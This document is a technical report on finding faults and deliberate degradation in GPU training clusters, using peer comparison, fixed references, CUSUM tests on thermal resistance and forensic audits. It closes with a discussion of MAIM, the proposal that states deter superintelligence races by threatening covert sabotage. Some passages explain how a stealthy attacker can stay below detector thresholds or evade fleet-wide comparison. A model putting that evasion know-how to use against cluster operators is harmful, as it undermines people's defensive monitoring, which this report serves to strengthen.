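Replacing a suspect machine quickly keeps the job running but can destroy evidence. Deng and colleagues could not always verify that a machine removed from a job had really been faulty. An operator worried about sabotage should save a removed machine's logs and settings, as with suspect firmware.

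### Aegis: finding the fault through the communication library

Alibaba Cloud rents GPUs to customers who generally won't let it modify their training code. Dong and colleagues therefore built part of their diagnosis system, Aegis, into the collective communication library, the software GPUs use to exchange results. This library is a separate component, so Alibaba could substitute its own version without changing the customers' code.

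The modified library counts the exchanges each GPU has started and the transfers it has requested and completed. If a job freezes and one GPU has started one exchange fewer than the others, that GPU got stuck in its calculation. If every GPU has started the exchange but one has unfinished transfers, the fault is somewhere in that GPU's communication, so Aegis checks the network at both ends.

When a job is slow rather than frozen, Aegis uses the time each GPU spends in the exchange. All the GPUs finish the exchange together, so the one that arrives last spends the least time in it. Aegis identifies GPU $i$ as slow if

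$$t_i < 0.8\,\bar{t}$$

where $t_i$ is its time in the exchange and $\bar{t}$ is the average for the group. The 0.8 applies to this waiting and communication time, so a GPU can cross the limit even if its calculations are much less than 20% slow.

Aegis also compares more than 20 ordinary readings across servers and flags any server with a reading that stays more than two standard deviations above the average for ten minutes. If the readings followed a normal distribution, about 23 out of 1,000 healthy servers would exceed that limit at any moment, so Aegis relies heavily on the ten-minute requirement to prevent false alarms. In one case, training steps became 26% longer while congestion signals at one network card rose from zero to more than 10,000 a second. A faulty link was silently dropping data, and training returned to normal after engineers removed the server.

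After Alibaba introduced the first version of Aegis, the time one of its own training projects lost to diagnosis fell by 71% in a month. It fell by a further 91% after the second version, and slowdowns fell by 71%. These are before-and-after figures from a project that also grew more than fortyfold, so they don't isolate the effect of Aegis.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that comparing readings can't find the cause when the readings change on every server. They also describe a bug in the network cards' firmware that caused a slowdown affecting many servers. A few congestion signals in a row could make a card limit itself to a very low speed. Engineers removed the affected servers, but the problem soon returned on others. They found the bug only by reproducing the problem offline, and the manufacturer confirmed it. Deliberately harmful firmware could produce the same pattern.

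Routine tests can also miss a fault if they don't resemble real work. One of Alibaba's switches silently dropped packets larger than 1 kilobyte, and the regular network test missed the fault because its packets were only 64 bytes. Alibaba has since added larger test packets.

Meta has built a newer tool on a similar principle. It collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which GPUs are waiting for which others. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures that made jobs freeze, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. It can also look for slow GPUs by checking which one joins exchanges last, but this test did not measure how well that works.

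### SuperBench: damage hidden by spare capacity

Microsoft's SuperBench, used in the company's Azure cloud since about 2022, tests servers before a job starts. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (*SuperBench*, 2024) developed it because built-in spares, such as extra links in network switches and spare rows in GPU memory, can hide gradual damage. In a test with 24 servers, some pairs of servers slowed down only after several switches had lost more than half of their spare links. Technicians often repair just enough to get a job running again, which leaves less protection against the next failure.

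Xiong and colleagues found that the average time between a server's incidents fell from 719 hours after its first incident to 152 hours after its twentieth. Part of that drop may be a selection effect, since only unusually unreliable servers reach 20 incidents. Counting the remaining spares is still worthwhile, because their loss won't show up in step time until too few are left.

SuperBench sets its standard by comparing servers. Each server runs the same benchmark, and SuperBench compares the whole distribution of results instead of just the average, so occasional slow moments count too. It then

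1. finds the result most similar to all the others
2. sets aside every server whose similarity to it is 95% or less
3. finds a new central result among the remaining servers, and repeats until it excludes no more.

The last central result becomes the standard for later tests. Running every benchmark takes a long time, so SuperBench also estimates how likely each server is to fail and chooses a shorter set of tests accordingly.

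During 90 days of building new clusters, SuperBench classed 10.36% of more than 3,000 servers as defective. A test of the network adapters flagged 6.04%, while a basic test of GPU arithmetic flagged only 0.23%. No independent check confirmed which servers were defective. Xiong and colleagues claim that SuperBench increases the time between incidents 22.6-fold, but that figure comes from a simulation that assumed the full set of tests would find every fault.

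The tests have to reproduce the conditions of real training. Some A100 servers passed when SuperBench tested calculation and communication separately, and slowed down only when they did both at once. The standard also depends on the servers used to set it, so if a whole delivery is slow from the start, SuperBench will treat that speed as normal.

### Screening for wrong results

Speed tests can't detect a GPU that quickly produces a wrong answer. Meta estimates that silent data corruption affects about one device in a thousand, and uses three methods to find such devices across its data centres:

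- Fleetscanner runs targeted tests while a server is out of service for maintenance, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.
- Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and covers the fleet in days.
- Hardware Sentinel runs no tests. It analyses software errors for patterns that point to a particular processor core. Meta says it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%, but doesn't define the measure.

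If a device becomes faulty at a random point in Fleetscanner's cycle, its next test comes three to four weeks later on average, which is a large part of a two-month training run. The test may also miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* adds that a maintenance test doesn't reproduce real operating conditions. The article promotes a competing product, but Meta's own account of these faults supports the point.

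In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, wrong numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

If one device in a thousand were faulty, a job of that size would have about 32 faulty ones. The lower number could mean that earlier screening removed many of them, or that many such faults never disturb training enough for anyone to notice.

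Salpekar and colleagues now also test individual servers with a small training run whose result should always be the same. They fix the data and switch off software features that make the arithmetic vary, then compare the saved checkpoints. A server with a different checkpoint is probably faulty. When a fault appears only in a larger group of servers, Meta repeatedly splits the cluster and runs a short training job on each part. With 4,000 servers, about 12 rounds of halving would isolate one machine if the fault reappears every time.

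Lockwood, in *silent data corruption*, notes that Google reported corruption "every week or two" and suggests checking for invalid numbers and sudden jumps in the training loss. These checks catch only the more obvious cases. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss could stay similar while the model's parameters drifted from the correct ones.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a way to catch harmful errors during training without repeating all the computation. The method looks for suspicious changes to the parameters and recomputes only the latest step when it finds one. The paper tests it on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

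Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, studied which calculations need the most protection. Errors in calculating how strongly one piece of text should affect another caused lasting damage. Their method therefore repeats that calculation and uses checks that need less computation elsewhere, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. They tested it with injected faults on models of about a billion parameters or less, so its accuracy and added running time on a frontier model remain uncertain.

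Injected faults may not behave like real ones, so Pei, Lausen and Karypis (*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, 2025) studied servers that Amazon had found to be faulty. They ran identical training jobs on these and on healthy servers, using software that should give exactly the same result each time, so they could attribute any difference to the hardware. Their comparison depends on having machines known to be healthy.

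### One GPU runs 8% slow

Suppose a job uses 1,000 GPUs. In each step, a GPU normally calculates for 5 seconds and then spends 1 second exchanging results. If one GPU starts taking 5.4 seconds to calculate, 8% longer than normal, the other 999 wait 0.4 seconds for the slow one before the exchange.

| | Normal | The slow GPU | The other 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 5.0 s | 5.4 s | 5.0 s |
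| Exchange, including waiting | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.4 s |
| Whole step | 6.0 s | 6.4 s | 6.4 s |

The operator can tell from the longer step that something is wrong, but not which GPU is responsible. The exchange times identify the GPU, because it spends only 1.0 second in the exchange while the average is almost exactly 1.4 seconds. The ratio is 0.71, below Aegis's limit of 0.8.

That test could miss the same GPU in a different job. If the exchange normally took 2 seconds, the slow GPU would still spend 2.0 seconds there and the others 2.4, a ratio of 0.83. In that case, the operator can compare the GPUs directly with a short benchmark. Suppose healthy GPUs complete it in 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, and the slow one takes 108. That is eight standard deviations above the average, far too much to be chance.

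Peer comparison has found the machine, but the operator still has to find the cause.

### Every GPU runs 8% slow

Now suppose all 1,000 GPUs take 5.4 seconds to calculate. They reach the exchange together and spend 1.0 second in it. The step again takes 6.4 seconds, but every GPU's exchange time equals the average, so the ratio is 1 for all of them.

The benchmark comparison fails as well. Peer comparison typically measures how far each result $x_i$ is from the average $\bar{x}$, in standard deviations $s$:

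$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s}$$

If every GPU takes 8% longer, then each $x_i$, the average and the standard deviation all grow by a factor of 1.08. The factor cancels:

$$\frac{1.08\,x_i - 1.08\,\bar{x}}{1.08\,s} = z_i$$

Every GPU has exactly the same score as before. More GPUs or a more sensitive threshold wouldn't help, because the slowdown affects both the GPUs' performance and the baseline it is compared against.

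A sudden rise in the job's step time, say from 6.0 to 6.4 seconds, might reveal the slowdown. But a researcher may have changed the model or the length of the training texts on the same day, and if the slowdown began before the job did, there is no earlier step time to compare with. The operator therefore needs a reference that the slowdown can't have affected.

### Choosing a fixed reference

The simplest fixed reference is an acceptance test, a set of benchmarks that the operator runs when the servers arrive. If a benchmark averaged 100 milliseconds then and now averages 108 on a sample of GPUs, the fleet has slowed, even though all the GPUs still run at the same speed as each other.

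The operator has to repeat the test under the original conditions, because a new driver, a different clock limit or warmer coolant could change the result by several per cent. The operator should keep the original test software and record the firmware, settings and temperature with each result. These records should be stored on a system that the cluster's administrators can't alter. A separate machine should time the test, because a compromised server could report a false duration that looks normal.

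SuperBench periodically updates its standards from new results. If an operator does this after the whole fleet has slowed, 108 milliseconds becomes the new standard, and later tests won't detect the slowdown. New standards are useful for new software, but the operator should keep the first one and explain any difference between the two.

An acceptance test can't show whether the servers were already slow on delivery. To check that, the operator needs the manufacturer's figures or results from another site. Microsoft has published SuperBench's benchmarks, so owners of the same server model can run the same tests and compare results.

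The other option is a protected set of control machines. They are the same model as the fleet's servers and run the same benchmarks, but have their own administrators and network, and preferably their own power and cooling. If the controls still take 100 milliseconds while the fleet takes 108, the cause affects only the fleet. If both slow down after the same driver update, the driver is the likely cause. The controls should therefore receive each update later than the fleet, after the operator has compared the two.

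A control set of 16 GPUs is enough to detect a small fleet-wide slowdown. With a standard deviation of 1%, the average of the 16 has a standard error of 0.25%, so the operator could detect a slowdown of about 0.75% at three standard errors. This assumes the GPUs vary independently, which is less likely if they are all in the same two servers. Sixteen GPUs are about 0.1% of a cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3.

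Controls that sit idle will age more slowly than the fleet, so after a year or two some of the difference between them could be ordinary wear. To account for this, the operator can run some controls at a normal training load and keep the rest mostly idle. Existing spares could partly serve as controls. Lablup's cluster, for example, kept three of its 63 servers in reserve. But spares in the same building, with the same firmware and administrators, would probably share any fault that affected the whole cluster.

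## Telling deliberate degradation from ordinary wear

A GPU whose cooling slowly gets worse can run at full speed until it fails, so benchmarks and step times may never reveal the problem. Its temperature rises, but at first by less than it normally varies from day to day. An operator can detect such a change by adding up small deviations over many days. On a large cluster this produces many false alarms, and even a true alarm shows only that something has changed, so it takes an investigation to find out whether somebody caused it.

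### A GPU's thermal resistance

A chip's temperature by itself is a poor guide, because it depends on the workload and on the coolant. Thermal resistance takes both into account:

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{chip}} - T_{\text{coolant}}}{P}$$

where $P$ is the GPU's power. A chip at 65 °C with coolant at 37 °C is 28 °C warmer than its coolant. At 700 watts its thermal resistance is 28/700, or 0.040 °C per watt. At 350 watts the difference should fall to about 14 °C, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

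The thermal resistance rises if the paste between the chip and its cold plate dries out, deposits clog the cold plate, or less coolant flows through it. It doesn't rise if somebody makes the coolant warmer, because the chip warms by the same amount. It barely rises if somebody raises the voltage, because power increases along with temperature. Coolant temperature and voltage therefore need separate checks. The readings used to calculate thermal resistance also need checking, and a heat balance can test the power and coolant readings.

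The residual is the measured thermal resistance minus the expected 0.040 °C per watt. Suppose a healthy GPU's daily average has a standard deviation of 0.001 °C per watt, or 0.7 °C at full power. Dividing the residual by 0.001 gives $z$, the number of standard deviations from the expected value. A reading of 0.0415 has a $z$ of 1.5, which is unremarkable on any one day.

### The cumulative-sum test

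The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total $S$ of these deviations:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + z - k)$$

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test raises an alarm when the running total $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$. E. S. Page devised it in 1954 for quality control in factories. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture by Bourazas (2026), explains the test's two parts. Subtracting $k$ from each reading pulls the total down while the equipment is healthy, so only a lasting rise can push it up. Resetting negative totals to zero stops months of good readings from masking a fault that starts today. The best $k$ is half the shift the operator most wants to detect, so $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation.

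The table follows one GPU with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Day | Thermal resistance (°C/W) | $z$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0403 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0389 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0418 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.0406 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.0414 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.0409 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 0.0421 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.0413 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm on day 8, although no reading was more than 2.1 standard deviations high. A simpler test that flags only single readings above three standard deviations would have raised no alarm. On average, that test takes about 44 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the cumulative sum takes about ten and gives slightly fewer false alarms.

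The total also gives a rough date for the change. Bourazas dates it to the first reading after the total was last at zero, which here is day 3. An investigator can look up who did what to that server around that time.

### Seventeen false alarms a day

Bourazas gives an approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund, for the average number of readings between false alarms:

$$\frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

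The formula assumes that the readings are independent and normally distributed. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, it gives an average of 938 days between false alarms. A table in SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a software manual, gives 931 days by a more exact method. One false alarm in two and a half years is tolerable on one GPU, but the same rate across 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used for Llama 3, would produce about 17 false alarms a day.

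Raising $h$ to 10 cuts that to about one every nine days but slows detection, as the table shows. The same formula gives the detection times, with $k$ reduced by the size of the shift.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Extra chip temperature at 700 W | Average days to an alarm, $h = 5$ | Average days to an alarm, $h = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 0 °C | 938 | 141,000 |
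| 0.25 | 0.2 °C | 142 | 2,070 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 °C | 38 | 125 |
| 1 | 0.7 °C | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.4 °C | 4 | 7 |

Raising the threshold is a good trade-off for a shift of one standard deviation, since false alarms become 150 times rarer and detection takes only twice as long. This follows from a general result, set out in the review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), that the best achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. The trade-off is much worse for very small shifts, where the higher threshold lengthens the delay from five months to nearly six years.

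An operator who cares mainly about small shifts should lower $k$ as well. In the SAS table, $k = 0.25$ and $h = 10$ detect a shift of half a standard deviation in 37 days, about as fast as the original settings, with less than half as many false alarms. Larger shifts take somewhat longer to detect.

All these figures are averages, and individual results vary widely. The software company SigmaXL simulated a chart that averages about 370 readings between false alarms, and half of its false alarms came within 255 readings. Cluster operators should therefore expect false alarms on some GPUs in the first few weeks.

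Real damage may also build up gradually. If thermal resistance rises steadily by one standard deviation over 100 days, the test with $h = 5$ takes roughly two months on average to detect it, because the rise is very small at first. Knoth (2024) published a free software package that calculates such delays more accurately.

The assumption least likely to hold is that readings are independent. A training job may heat a GPU in the same way for weeks, so one high reading makes another more likely the next day. Bourazas shows that a chart designed for 200 readings between false alarms gets one every 38 if each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and test the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but makes the test less sensitive, because yesterday's high reading already predicts part of today's.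 With the same correlation, a shift of one standard deviation shrinks to about 0.58, and detection takes 28 days instead of ten.

Halme and Koivunen suggest another way to judge a large monitoring system, by the share of its alarms that are false. Suppose one GPU a day develops a real cooling fault. With $h = 5$, about 95% of the alarms are false, and technicians will soon stop taking them seriously. With $h = 10$, about 10% are false.

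### Pooling GPUs that share a coolant loop

A dirty filter or a slow pump affects every GPU on a coolant loop, so their average shows the change more clearly than any one of them. The standard deviation of an average of $n$ GPUs is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for one GPU and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them on the same day.

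A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 142 days to find on one GPU. If the same shift affects 64 GPUs whose variations are independent ($\rho = 0$), averaging cuts the noise by a factor of eight. The shift is then two standard deviations of the average, and the test finds it in four days. Averaging also leaves fewer charts to watch. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs has 256 loops of 64 GPUs, and with $h = 10$ their charts would together produce a false alarm about once in 18 months.

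Shared noise limits the gain from averaging. If $\rho$ is only 0.1, averaging 64 GPUs cuts the noise by a factor of three instead of eight, and detecting the same shift takes 17 days. Adding more GPUs barely helps, because the gain can never exceed $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, or about 3.2. All 64 calculations use the same coolant thermometer, and if its error varies by 0.22 °C from day to day, that is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. In that case, a second thermometer would improve detection more than another thousand GPUs. Subtracting the average of the other loops would remove noise common to the whole building, but it would also hide an attack on the whole building.

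Averaging also hides a fault in a single GPU. If one GPU out of 64 shifts by one standard deviation, the average moves by only an eighth of the average's own standard deviation, which is practically invisible. Halme and Koivunen found the same trade-off when they compared six methods on 100 simulated data streams. Methods that ignore weak signals were fastest when one stream had changed, and a method that combines information from all the streams did increasingly well as more of them changed. An operator doesn't know which kind of change to expect, so it makes sense to run a chart for each GPU and another for each loop. Running both produces more false alarms than running either alone, and the thresholds should allow for that.

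### Measuring a detector by the damage it allows

Researchers usually test detectors on a fixed set of attacks and report the share they catch. That share is a poor guide to how a detector would perform against an intruder who knows it and adapts to it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays below the threshold, so the detection rate is zero by definition. They therefore measured how far the attacker could push the plant per unit of time without triggering an alarm, and compared detectors that had the same average time between false alarms.

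The experiments used a room-sized water treatment plant. In a preliminary trial, a false acidity reading made the plant add too much acid, and both a single-reading test and a cumulative-sum test detected the problem. Only the cumulative-sum test detected a pump that kept running while its status signal showed it as off.

The differences were larger against the adaptive attacker. On a storage tank, the single-reading test could prevent an overflow only with a threshold so low that it gave constant false alarms. The cumulative sum test prevented an overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues estimated that interval from eight hours of normal running, so it is based on only about three false alarms. A training cluster couldn't tolerate a rate anywhere near that for each GPU. The evidence that the cumulative sum test performs better is stronger, because it also did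 so in data from a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers and in simulations of a power grid. Most of the earlier research that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had used single-reading tests.

Better models of the plant also reduced the damage an attacker could do undetected. Acid starts to damage the plant's filters below a pH of 5. When the detector used the best model, the attacker needed more than five minutes to lower the pH that far undetected, compared with less than three minutes for two simpler models. At the water utility, a model that predicted one signal from a closely related one allowed less undetected manipulation than a model of each signal alone, provided that the attacker had falsified only one of the two.

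An intruder who controls every sensor and every control signal can keep the residuals at zero whatever the plant does, so no threshold on the residuals would detect the attack. One possible defence is to check the sensor itself. An abstract on the research site CPS-VO describes work on two water testbeds that identified individual sensors from the pattern of noise in their residuals. The method detected attacks designed to evade a statistical detector, and recognised many of the sensors with more than 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, it would still make too many mistakes for routine use on thousands of GPUs, but it could help to examine a few suspect sensors. Physical watermarking or an independent sensor is probably more practical for cooling equipment.

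### Choosing sensors and inspection intervals

For slow damage to GPUs, a sensible measure is the extra ageing that can build up before an alarm:

extra ageing = (acceleration factor − 1) × time to alarm

The acceleration factor comes from the Arrhenius relation. The table applies it to a chip that normally runs at 65 °C, with the usual activation energy of 0.7 eV.

| Change | Monitoring | Time to alarm | Extra ageing by then |
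|---|---|---|---|
| Worse heat transfer, chip 0.7 °C hotter | Thermal resistance, $h = 5$ | 10 days on average | Half a day |
| Worse heat transfer, chip 0.7 °C hotter | Thermal resistance, $h = 10$ | 20 days on average | 1 day |
| Warmer coolant, chip 5 °C hotter | Thermal resistance only | Never | 153 days a year |
| Warmer coolant, chip 5 °C hotter | Independent coolant thermometer, read every 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 38 days |
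| Warmer coolant, chip 5 °C hotter | Independent coolant thermometer, read daily | Up to 1 day | Up to 0.4 days |

By this measure, the higher threshold takes half a day off a GPU's life and removes more than 99% of the false alarms, so the operator should choose it. The coolant thermometer matters far more, because without it even a cluster with excellent charts could lose five months of GPU life every year.

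The operator can use the same formula to set the inspection interval for anything it can't monitor continuously. Suppose it will accept losing 1% of a GPU's five-year life, about 18 days, to coolant that is 5 °C too warm. Each day at that temperature ages the GPU by an extra 0.42 days, so the operator has to check the coolant with an independent thermometer at least every 43 days. To catch larger temperature errors within the same limit, it has to check more often.

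Operators using portable instruments must also decide how long to leave one on each rack. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for a monitor that can watch only one data stream at a time. The monitor stays on a stream until the cumulative sum either reaches the alarm threshold or falls back to zero, then moves to the next. It therefore spends little time on healthy racks and more on suspicious ones. The basic version visits the racks in a fixed order. A random order seems safer against a saboteur, though it gives up some of the mathematical guarantees.

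### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose that one in 10,000 alarms comes from sabotage. Suppose also that an investigator finds somebody raised the temperature alarm limit in the week the thermal resistance began to rise. If that would happen in half of all sabotage cases and in 1% of innocent ones, the evidence is 50 times likelier under sabotage. The probability of sabotage is then

$$\frac{50 \times 0.0001}{50 \times 0.0001 + 0.9999} \approx 0.5\%$$

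So the cause is innocent 199 times out of 200, even though the evidence sounds damning. Nobody knows the true starting probability of sabotage, because there are no confirmed cases to estimate it from. Operators of a cluster that a rival state has threatened should assume a higher one. If it were one in 100, the same evidence would raise the probability of sabotage to 34%.

Independent findings quickly raise the probability of sabotage. If it starts at one in 10,000, two independent findings of this strength raise it to 20% and three raise it to 93%. But investigators can easily count the same evidence twice. A changed limit, a gap in the log and a missing repair ticket look like three separate findings, but one technician who skipped the paperwork on a busy night could explain them all.

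Even a 0.5% probability of sabotage can justify an investigation, though not an accusation. If successful sabotage would cost the owner $10 million, the expected loss is $50,000, which is more than the cost of several days of an engineer's time.

### The audit after an alarm

To preserve evidence, staff should copy the logs and current settings to a separate system and put any removed parts into labelled storage before anyone restarts a server, resets its error counters or sends a part back to the supplier. Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras (2025), in *Everyone Needs AIR*, found that standards for operational technology stress the importance of preserving evidence but don't specify what data to capture. Guidance for ordinary IT specifies what a report should contain but doesn't account for the constraints of physical plant.

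A training cluster falls between the two, so its operator should write its own list in advance. It should probably include:

- GPU error counts, temperatures, power and clock limits
- firmware reports and the management controllers' event logs
- coolant flow, temperatures and pump settings, from the controller and from independent sensors
- the job schedule
- logins, door records, contractor visits and repair tickets.

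Salfati and Pease (2022), in *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)*, offer a procedure that escalates in steps according to the seriousness of the event. This suits a cluster with frequent alarms, because most of them should be resolved at the first step. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, covers several attack scenarios and recovery.

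If a server runs hot, staff can swap it with a healthy one from a rack on another coolant loop and see whether each runs hot in its new position.

| Result of the swap | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| The problem moves with the server | The GPU, its cold plate, or settings stored on the server |
| The problem stays in the rack position | Coolant flow, the power feed or the rack's controller |
| Both servers now have the problem | A fault in the rack that leaves lasting damage |
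| The problem disappears | A poor connection that the move repaired |

To confirm a shift of one standard deviation at three standard errors, the operator needs about 18 daily readings before the swap and 18 after it. A shift of three standard deviations needs only two of each. Moving whole servers is better than moving single GPUs, because removing a cold plate means replacing the thermal paste, which may fix the fault and remove the evidence. If several servers are affected, staff should leave at least one untouched.

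The investigator compares the settings in the copy made at the start with the approved ones, including alarm limits, power limits and pump speeds, and looks for a change ticket and a login for each difference. Attestation can verify the firmware at the same time. The start date estimated from the cumulative sum helps rule out some changes as the cause. A setting changed two months after the temperature began to rise can't have started the rise, though somebody may have changed it to hide the rise or compensate for it.

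Investigators can check whether failures cluster by batch or maintenance history. If 40 GPUs fail at random, about ten should come from a batch that makes up a quarter of the fleet. If 30 of the 40 do instead, the batch may be at fault, but servers from one delivery usually go into the same hall, so the cause may be the hall. To tell which, they can look at GPUs from that batch in other halls and ask the manufacturer about other customers' failures. The comparison has to allow for how long and how hot each GPU has run, including those that haven't failed yet. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, can do this.

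Investigators should photograph, X-ray and electrically test the failed parts before cutting any open, because cutting is irreversible. Cracked solder suggests temperature cycling, a burnt voltage regulator suggests an electrical fault, and deposits in a cold plate suggest a problem with the coolant. Because the supplier may be responsible for the fault, an independent laboratory should also examine some of the parts, and the operator should keep others in reserve.

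A laboratory can also compare the damage with the temperature record. Suppose that chips whose telemetry shows two years at 65 °C have the damage expected after ten years at that temperature. By the Arrhenius relation, heat could have caused that much damage in two years only if the chips ran at about 89 °C. Either the record is false or something other than heat caused the damage. A mismatch in one chip is weak evidence, because chips vary and nobody can measure their wear this precisely, but the same mismatch in dozens of chips would be hard to dismiss.

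### Signs of intent and their innocent doubles

Signs of concealment are better evidence of intent than the damage itself, because wear can raise a chip's temperature but can't delete a log entry or make a hot chip report a low temperature. Most of these signs still have a possible innocent explanation that the investigator has to rule out.

| Finding | Innocent cause that looks similar | How to tell them apart |
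|---|---|---|
| A controller reports normal flow while an independent meter shows less | A scaling error or a drifting meter | Recalibrate both meters and find out when the scaling changed |
| Somebody raised an alarm limit shortly before the temperature rose | An engineer silenced a nuisance alarm | Check whether that alarm had been going off repeatedly |
| Log entries are missing for the critical period | A full disk or a network fault | See whether unrelated logs have the same gap |
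| Failures are concentrated in one project's servers | That project runs hotter jobs | Move the project to other servers |
| Heat damage doesn't match the recorded temperatures | A hot spot away from the sensor, or a bad batch | Test healthy parts from the same batch |
| The problem stops whenever somebody inspects the server | Inspectors reseat connectors or stop the job | Watch it with an independent sensor and leave it alone |

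Even real concealment may have a less serious motive than sabotage. A technician who set a pump wrongly might edit the record to protect his job, without ever having meant to damage the cluster. Harmful changes that recur after staff have corrected them are stronger evidence of sabotage, especially if they come through different accounts or systems. Scripts or firmware with no function except to cause or hide the damage are also stronger evidence.

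Innocent hardware failures can look suspicious, as they did on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), a conference paper, reports that the machine's 18,688 GPUs needed three rounds of repair. In 2016, after about four years of service, GPUs began to fail in an unexpected way. The failures depended on where a GPU sat in the machine and how the scheduler assigned jobs, and GPUs further from the cool air were more likely to fail. On an AI cluster today, a sudden rise in failures that followed certain racks and jobs would seem to warrant an investigation.

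The cause was corrosion from silver sulfide that had formed on a resistor on the GPU boards, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the study. The boards' manufacturer had used a resistor without protection against sulfur. Differences in heat explained much of the pattern because they affected which boards failed first. Investigators using statistics alone would have suspected the racks and the scheduler, and they had to examine the boards to find the resistor.

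When an audit ends without a clear answer, as many will, the operator should record the cause as "unknown" rather than "wear" and keep the parts and logs for several years. The older version of Stuxnet sat in a malware collection for more than five years before anybody recognised it, and investigators may likewise be able to explain old GPU failures using what they learn from a later case.

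## Sabotage between states as a proposed deterrent

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that states will threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, and that this threat could stop any one state from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Slow, hidden damage to training hardware is poorly suited to this kind of deterrence, because a state has to know about a threat to be deterred by it.

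### The argument, claim by claim

The argument begins with a descriptive claim, that a state would see a rival's lead in AI as a threat to its survival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that a state with superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. The most likely route to superintelligence is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A small lead could then grow very quickly, and even allies would be in danger if the leading state lost control of the resulting AI.

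The claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt also describes present conditions, and better security could make it less true. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, lax security at most AI companies, and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

States must also be able to tell when to act. The clearest red line in the proposal is a large fleet of AIs doing fully automated research. Hendrycks expects this research to take months and to be visible from outside. The proposal also recommends inspections and other transparency measures, which would make the research more likely to be visible.

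From these claims, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that the threat of sabotage will restrain states. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney separates two versions of this conclusion that critics have confused. The descriptive version predicts that threats or attacks will stop one country from building superintelligence alone. The normative version recommends making such a standoff more stable, because it is the safest path available. States would do this by discussing red lines, agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities, and not protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as an escalation.

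Delaney gives the descriptive version a probability of about 25%, which is the product of three estimates. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These estimates are one analyst's judgement, but they show that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is more likely than not.

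Covertly degrading a training run is near the bottom of the proposed escalation scale. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the order as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

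### Can states see enough, and would sabotage stop anyone?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but they are poor guides to progress that comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread over many laboratories. The spying needed to follow it can also be used for theft.

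Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress can be dangerous. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a secret race and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough. Arnold thinks that if waiting could leave a state permanently dominated by its rival, each side will feel pressure to strike first.

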